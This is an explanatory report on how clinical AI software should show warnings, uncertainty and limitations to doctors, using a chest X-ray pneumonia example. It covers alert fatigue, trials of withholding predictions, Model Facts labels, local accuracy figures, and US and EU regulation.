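Even a good detector gives many false warnings when out-of-scope cases are rare. Suppose 3% of 1,000 cases are out of scope, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| In scope | about 48 | about 922 | 970 |

The doctors see about 72 warnings, of which 24, or one in three, are correct. Six out-of-scope cases pass without a warning. Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the warnings correct but lets more out-of-scope cases pass. For example, if the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of in-scope cases but caught only half of the out-of-scope ones, 60% of warnings would be correct, but 15 cases would pass without a warning. The share of correct warnings depends even more on how rare out-of-scope cases are. With the original detector and only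 five out-of-scope cases in 1,000, about one warning in 14 would be correct.

Even when a warning is correct, the AI's answer may still be right. If the AI is right on 90% of in-scope cases and 50% of out-of-scope ones, it would be right on about 55 of the 72 flagged cases. A doctor who sees a warning should trust the answer less than usual, but she would often be wrong if she assumed the opposite.

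### Warnings that clinicians override

Clinical software already produces many alerts, and clinicians dismiss most alerts of some kinds. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. If doctors dismissed 87% of both correct and false out-of-scope warnings, they would act on only about three of the 24 correct ones.

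The review also describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later check classed 92% of these as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted the new version better. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can lead to alert fatigue, in which overriding becomes a habit and clinicians also dismiss the alerts that could prevent harm.

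Override rates are a poor measure of alert fatigue, though. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, a clinician may override an alert for a good reason. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Some may have clicked whichever reason was quickest, but these are sensible responses to a single high reading. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also says that researchers understand alert fatigue poorly and measure it inconsistently.

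A warning that is right one time in three is much better than one that is right 8% of the time. A doctor who reads 50 X-rays would also see only three or four of them. But they would appear among all the other alerts on her screen, and she might never learn which warnings had been correct.

### Showing the answer with a warning

Software can respond to an out-of-scope flag in three main ways: show the answer with a warning, show the answer but hide the explanation, or withhold the answer and say why.

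There are very few trials to guide the choice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review published in February 2026, found only two studies of telling clinicians how certain the AI was, and their results were mixed. The closest experiments tested uncertainty scores or missing answers, not a warning that a particular patient was out of scope. An uncertainty score is an imperfect substitute for that warning because a network can be highly confident about an unsuitable image.

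The most encouraging result came from a trial with 30 pharmacists, who each did 100 mock checks of filled prescriptions with AI and 100 without (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*). Half saw only the AI's advice, which was wrong 21% of the time, and the other half also saw its confidence. A companion paper, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, reports that showing the AI's confidence led to faster decisions and protected pharmacists against wrong advice to approve a misfilled medicine. When confidence wasn't shown, wrong advice lowered accuracy.

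Other results are less encouraging. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with the AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. But the researchers had deliberately included some wrong predictions with misleadingly low uncertainty scores. The 12 responses cover both these predictions and those with high uncertainty, so they don't show how often the experts ignored a useful warning.

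Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that high confidence scores increased the trust of 28 health professionals but also led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Higher trust and shorter reviews are improvements only if the outlines were good, and neither measure shows whether the physicians caught more of the bad ones.

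The software could also list several possible answers when its confidence is low. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested such lists in a large online experiment. The lists had some advantage over ordinary predictions on images unlike the training data, especially when the lists were short, but on easy images they did no better and sometimes worse. A list can't help with a disease the model wasn't trained to recognize, because it won't contain the right answer.

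### Hiding the explanation

For a flagged case, the software could show its answer without the heat map or rationale, so the doctor at least wouldn't see persuasive reasons for it. Kayser's results give some support for hiding the rationale, since participants were more likely to accept wrong advice when the rationale contained true statements about the film. But the word "pneumonia" could still anchor the doctor, and she would lose the chance to notice that the heat map highlights an area that makes no sense.

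None of these trials tested hiding explanations only on flagged cases. The February 2026 review describes a study in which explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. If that finding is replicated, hiding explanations on flagged cases could be right for the emergency doctor but wrong for a radiologist.

### Withholding the answer

Withholding the AI's prediction also removes the anchor. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) with people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Each person judged 80 difficult photographs, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but couldn't see its prediction.

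Those conditions favoured withholding. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. With only two possible answers, its predictions were no better than chance, so hiding them removed no useful information. In the invented example above, however, withholding every flagged answer would hide about 17 wrong answers and 55 right ones.

The team that tested heat maps from biased models also ran the main clinical trial of withholding predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine real patients' cases of acute respiratory failure and chose among treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly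 assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Predictions for the patient's other conditions stayed on the screen.

| Decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong* | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
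| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

*About 11% of the withheld predictions were actually right, to imitate an imperfect detector.

Withholding wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but it didn't help patients who needed treatment. For these patients, the AI errs by predicting that the condition is unlikely. Clinicians left out the treatment about as often when they saw the deferral message as when they saw that wrong prediction. They seem to have read "the model defers to you" as "probably not". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest this, and add that the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. If the emergency doctor's screen showed "pneumonia: likely" and "heart failure: the model defers to you", she might treat only the pneumonia.

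This happened even though everyone in the withholding group had to tick a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Experience with decision support may help more than instructions. Clinicians who had used it before missed needed treatments 2 percentage points more often with AI than without it, compared with 13 points more often among those who hadn't. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference in missed treatments between the two groups was significant.

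The cases without AI always came first, so some of the ten-point rise in missed treatments could reflect tiredness or a general drift towards treating less. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem and supports the main conclusion that withholding predictions didn't reduce missed treatments. The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real detector would withhold far more correct predictions, so the gain in accuracy from 50% to 55% is probably close to a best case.

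The message in the trial gave no reason for the missing prediction. "No result: not tested on patients with one lung" might be harder to mistake for good news, but that remains to be tested. A reason could also help the doctor decide what to do next. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis from patient records, labels a patient "indeterminate" when the data resemble neither the septic nor the non-septic patients it has stored for comparison. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports that this happened in roughly 20% of prediction periods for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it.

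At a second hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised about 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler network. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean less than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Part of the improvement may come from other differences between the models, such as how they handle missing data. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating the reasons for an indeterminate result, so that missing data, for example, would prompt staff to order more tests.

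*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used records of 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after COMPOSER was introduced in two emergency departments. This before-and-after comparison evaluates the whole system, including its alerts to nurses, so it can't isolate the effect of the "indeterminate" label.

### Cases without a warning

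After seeing a few warnings, doctors may take the absence of one to mean the software has approved the case. This has some basis, as does trusting an unmarked mammogram. In the invented example, the chance that a case is out of scope falls from 3% to about 0.6% when no warning appears.

But a detector of unfamiliar cases isn't designed to catch ordinary mistakes. With the accuracy figures assumed earlier, the AI gives 112 wrong answers in 1,000 cases, and about 95 of them come without a warning. Nearly all of those 95 are mistakes on patients within the AI's scope. If the detector can't recognise diseases the AI wasn't trained on, clinicians also can't tell from the lack of a warning whether a patient has one.

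A display could reduce the confusion by listing the completed checks and any missing information, for example "Age and image view checked; surgical history not available". The doctor would then know that nobody had ruled out an earlier operation, and could ask the man or look for a scar.

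## Stating a system's limitations on the screen

The emergency doctor's screen already shows one limitation in the small grey line about portable X-rays. The developer could have put it elsewhere, or worded it so that she could use it.

### Three places for the same fact

If the fact appeared only in the manual, the doctor would have to suspect that the type of film matters, find the right page, and remember that this man's film is portable in order to use it. She is unlikely to do all that while he is struggling to breathe.

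A label one click away would save a doctor most of the searching, but she would still have to decide to open it. As with an explanation behind a button, she may not bother when the alert looks plausible, which is when the information in it would help her most. If doctors open the label for 5% of alerts, it can influence at most 5% of their decisions, however well the developer has written it.

Image files usually record which machine took them, so the result screen can show the line about portable X-rays only when one is open. The doctor then doesn't have to remember the limitation or work out whether it applies. She can still overlook the line or give it too little weight, but it is on the screen when she makes her decision.

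The manual and the label are still useful. A hospital choosing software needs the full test results, and a radiologist may want to know how many portable films the developer tested.

### The Model Facts label

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed "Model Facts", a one-page label for clinicians who use a model's output. The idea followed a discussion of a model that predicted which newly admitted patients would die in hospital. The model was meant to prompt early conversations about the goals of care, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

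The question reminded the team of an older model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for others with pneumonia. The patients with asthma did better because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to choose patients for less intensive treatment could have harmed those with asthma. Both models could be accurate at the task their developers had set but dangerous when used for another, and a clinician couldn't tell this from the score.

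The label has seven main sections. The last column of this table fills them in for the emergency doctor's software, using the invented figures from earlier.

| Section | What it covers | Pneumonia software |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is, and where it is in use | Pneumonia detector, version 3, this hospital |
| Summary | A brief description | Flags possible pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays |
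| Mechanism | How the model calculates its score | A neural network scores the image from 0 to 100% |
| Validation and performance | Test results, including results for local patients | Flags 85% of pneumonia; wrongly flags 20% of other patients, or 40% on portable films |
| Uses and directions | The target patients and how to use the output | Adults with breathing problems; a doctor also reads the film |
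| Warnings | Settings and uses to avoid | Doesn't look for heart failure or fractures |
| Other information | Further details and links to publications | Full test results |

Sendak and colleagues' example label, for a model that predicts sepsis, warns clinicians not to use the model in settings where no one has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns them not to let the model's output assign treatment automatically. Sendak and colleagues note that publications about models rarely discuss warnings or directions for use.

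They also criticise the AUC, a common measure of performance. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. This is of little use to a doctor with one alert about one patient. The sample label includes the AUC anyway, along with the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), which is much closer to what the doctor wants to know.

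A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere needs a new label, because performance can change with the patients. Sendak and colleagues left open whether the label should appear in the patient's electronic record, in separate software or in an online registry. They quoted the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed that it is easy to publish information but hard to get it to the people who need it in a form they can understand and assess. They also called for rigorous testing of the label before anyone adopted it.

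### Longer cards and shorter questions

Later labels cover more. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025) template has fields for monitoring a model's performance and fairness after a hospital starts using it, and for its funders and external testers. *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024), from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), includes fields for "cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases" and for known risks and limitations. An article in ACR Bulletin reports that some physicians wanted more information than a Model Facts label could hold, so the developers wrote an instruction manual for their mortality models.

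Clinicians ask for this kind of background. *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* describes a design study in which 46 clinicians and other stakeholders at an academic medical centre discussed a prototype label. They considered it necessary to know, among other things, who had developed the model, who used it, and its methodology. This information is worth having before trusting a model at all, but it is the same for every patient.

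*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalyses interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians emphasised how to use and act on the AI's output in their existing work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures. Clinicians in different roles also needed to know different things.

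Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and people don't always know which information would improve their decisions. Kayser's participants, for instance, preferred text that made them easier to mislead. Still, the interviews suggest two ways a label can fail even when someone reads it. AI experts usually write the labels and may fill them with the measures they find interesting. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support for responding to uncertainty or errors, so they may not know what to do when a label warns that the AI could be wrong.

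### Two lines for a portable X-ray

For the man with suspected pneumonia, the software could reduce the label to two lines directly below the answer:

> On portable X-rays, about half of pneumonia alerts are false, compared with about one in three overall. This system looks only for pneumonia. Check for heart failure before treating.

The first line comes from "validation and performance". It keeps the result for portable films because that result applies to this patient and, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, could change the doctor's plan. It gives the share of false alerts instead of the specificity because a doctor who reads "specificity 60%" still has to combine it with how common pneumonia is among her patients, which few people can do in their heads. It also includes the overall figure because she may not know whether "half" is unusual.

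This share depends on how common pneumonia is among the hospital's patients, so the developer can't calculate one figure for every hospital. In the invented example, 30% of the men had pneumonia. If only 10% did, about four in five alerts on portable films would be false.

The second line combines a warning about scope with a direction for use. It ends with an action, which is what Mingels's clinicians wanted.

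The two lines leave out the version, the mechanism, the AUC and the funding. None of these could change what the doctor does for this man, so they can go behind a link. The second line could arguably be cut too, because it would be equally true of every alert and doctors could soon stop noticing it.

Nobody has tested this wording on clinicians. An experimenter could compare the two lines with the original grey sentence by measuring how far each lowers doctors' estimates of pneumonia.

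### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how physicians use AI, seems at first to offer the best evidence for showing a local figure like "half of alerts on portable films". According to its abstract, a controlled study of 272 people found that information about an AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The information about similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

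The participants were not clinicians. The experiment appears to be the one reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by most of the same researchers with the same number of participants. The researchers recruited American adults online and asked them to judge from a table of facts, such as age, education and working hours, whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice questions, each participant answered 40 that counted towards a bonus. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

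One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other three saw the answer with either a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, the AI's confidence in that answer, or its accuracy for similar individuals next to the overall 80%.

The researchers chose the AI's eight errors. In four, the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, so either figure gave some warning. In the other four, both figures were above 80% and therefore misleading. The last three columns of the table show how each addition multiplied the odds of following the AI, compared with seeing the answer alone. A value of 1 means no change.

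| What people saw | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, figures low | AI wrong, figures high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The statement about overall accuracy seems to have made people follow the AI slightly more whether it was right or wrong, although only the increase for correct advice was statistically significant. The two case-by-case figures were more useful because they made people more willing to accept correct advice and to reject wrong advice when the figure was low.

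When the AI was wrong and both figures were high, showing either figure made people more likely to follow the wrong answer. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those who saw the accuracy for similar individuals had 1.9 times the odds of following it, and those who saw the confidence had 2.8 times the odds. The difference between the two figures was not significant, so the preprint's results don't support the abstract's claim about cases where the AI was wrong but confident. The local accuracy figure also couldn't have exposed those errors, because the researchers had picked cases in which it was high too. A local figure that catches confident mistakes would be very valuable, but testing for that requires cases where confidence is high and local accuracy is low.

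The differences in average scores are also modest. People who saw the local figure got about one more question right out of 40 than those who saw only the answer. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Both case-by-case groups did significantly better than the group without AI, but the researchers collected that group's data separately and did not assign people to it at random.

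The finding about overall accuracy may not apply in a hospital either. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, so those who saw only the AI's answer could work out that it erred about one time in five, and telling them so added little. An emergency doctor rarely gets that feedback, so she could learn something from an overall accuracy figure.

It is still unknown whether showing clinicians an AI's error rate on similar cases improves their decisions. In the closest test with physicians, Solomon and colleagues showed similar X-rays from past patients but not how often the AI had been wrong about them.

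### How to calculate a local figure

Behzad and colleagues trained one model to predict income and a second, a decision tree, to predict where the first would make mistakes. A decision tree sorts cases into small groups through a series of simple questions, such as whether a person works more than a certain number of hours. For each group, the researchers counted how often the first model had been right. A participant might then see "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

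The tree was only 66% accurate in identifying whether the first model had made a mistake.

A hospital could produce a figure for its X-ray software in three steps:

1. Choose the features that make cases similar, such as a portable film and a patient over 80.
2. Collect past alerts on such patients for which a later test, such as a CT scan, settled the diagnosis.
3. Count the false alerts, and show the result with the number of cases behind it.

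The past cases must be ones the model wasn't trained on. Behzad's income model was right about 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones, so a count based on the training cases would have overstated its accuracy on new cases.

A narrower definition of "similar" makes the figure more relevant to the patient but leaves fewer cases to count. In this invented example, half of the alerts in every group were false:

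| Similar cases | Alerts checked | False alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable film | 800 | 400 | 47% to 53% |
| Portable film, patient over 80 | 90 | 45 | 40% to 60% |
| Portable film, patient over 80, earlier lung surgery | 6 | 3 | 19% to 81% |

If the screen showed "50% false" for all three, the last figure would look as reliable as the first. Showing "3 of 6" is less misleading, but a busy doctor may not adjust for the small sample. The software could also set a minimum, such as 50 cases, and use the wider group when the narrow one falls below it.

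Another option is to blend the two groups' rates. Suppose five of the narrow group's six alerts had been false, or 83%. If the hospital counts the wider group's 50% rate as 20 extra alerts, 10 of them false, the blended rate is 15 out of 26, or 58%. The narrow group's results count for more as the group grows. When there are no similar cases, the software should say that the patient may be out of scope instead of showing the wider group's rate.

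The second step can go wrong even with plenty of cases. Doctors order CT scans mainly when they are unsure or the patient is very ill, so the alerts with a confirmed diagnosis aren't typical. The count also goes out of date when the developer updates the model, because those errors came from the old version.

### What the rules require

US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document it revised in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the fourth criterion, the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on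 the recommendations themselves.

That criterion doesn't specify where on the screen the basis for a recommendation must appear. It also covers only that basis, so a written rationale might satisfy it without mentioning how often such alerts are wrong.

The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The emergency doctor's X-ray software is therefore a medical device, subject to the FDA's device rules. The guidance also isn't legally enforceable, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026).

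Law firms differ on how the revision treats automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns about automation bias and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. Both could be right if the FDA dropped the discussion under one criterion and kept the concern under another.

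A second set of US rules covers electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified products that offer a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some, including the tool's intended population, known risks and limits, and performance. Duke adapted its label to these requirements in *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

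In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to "fully remove" these requirements, according to its fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC went ahead with the removal in a final rule on October 28, 2026, which takes effect on December 28.

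ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Its final reasoning drew on developers' reports of low engagement by clinical users. These reports may well be accurate, but they are weak evidence that clinicians have no use for the information. A link could satisfy the rule's requirement for access to the attributes, and few busy people follow a link to 31 items. The reports would be a good reason to move one or two of the items onto the result screen.

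Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that cover each system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions are for the organisation that deploys the system, so a provider could comply by sending them to a hospital even if its doctors never read them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Article 14 doesn't require a warning beside each result, though a regulator might decide that a doctor can't oversee the software properly without one. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists,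 and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers the X-ray software? | Documents or screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, not legally binding | Outside the exemption, because it analyses images | Basis open to review; place not specified |
| US source attributes | ONC's removal takes effect on December 28 | Probably not, unless it is part of certified record software | Available to users; a link is enough |
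| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Starts in August 2028 for medical devices | Probably | Instructions for use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in August 2028 for medical devices | Probably | Interface design, but no specific warning |

Hospitals that want the line about portable X-rays on the result screen will therefore mostly have to ask for it. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the capabilities that certification used to guarantee are likely to depend on contracts instead. A hospital could require the developer to show the local share of false alerts on every portable X-ray, with the number of cases and the date of the count. The contract would also have to specify who checks past alerts against later CT scans, because the developer can't calculate the share without the hospital's records.
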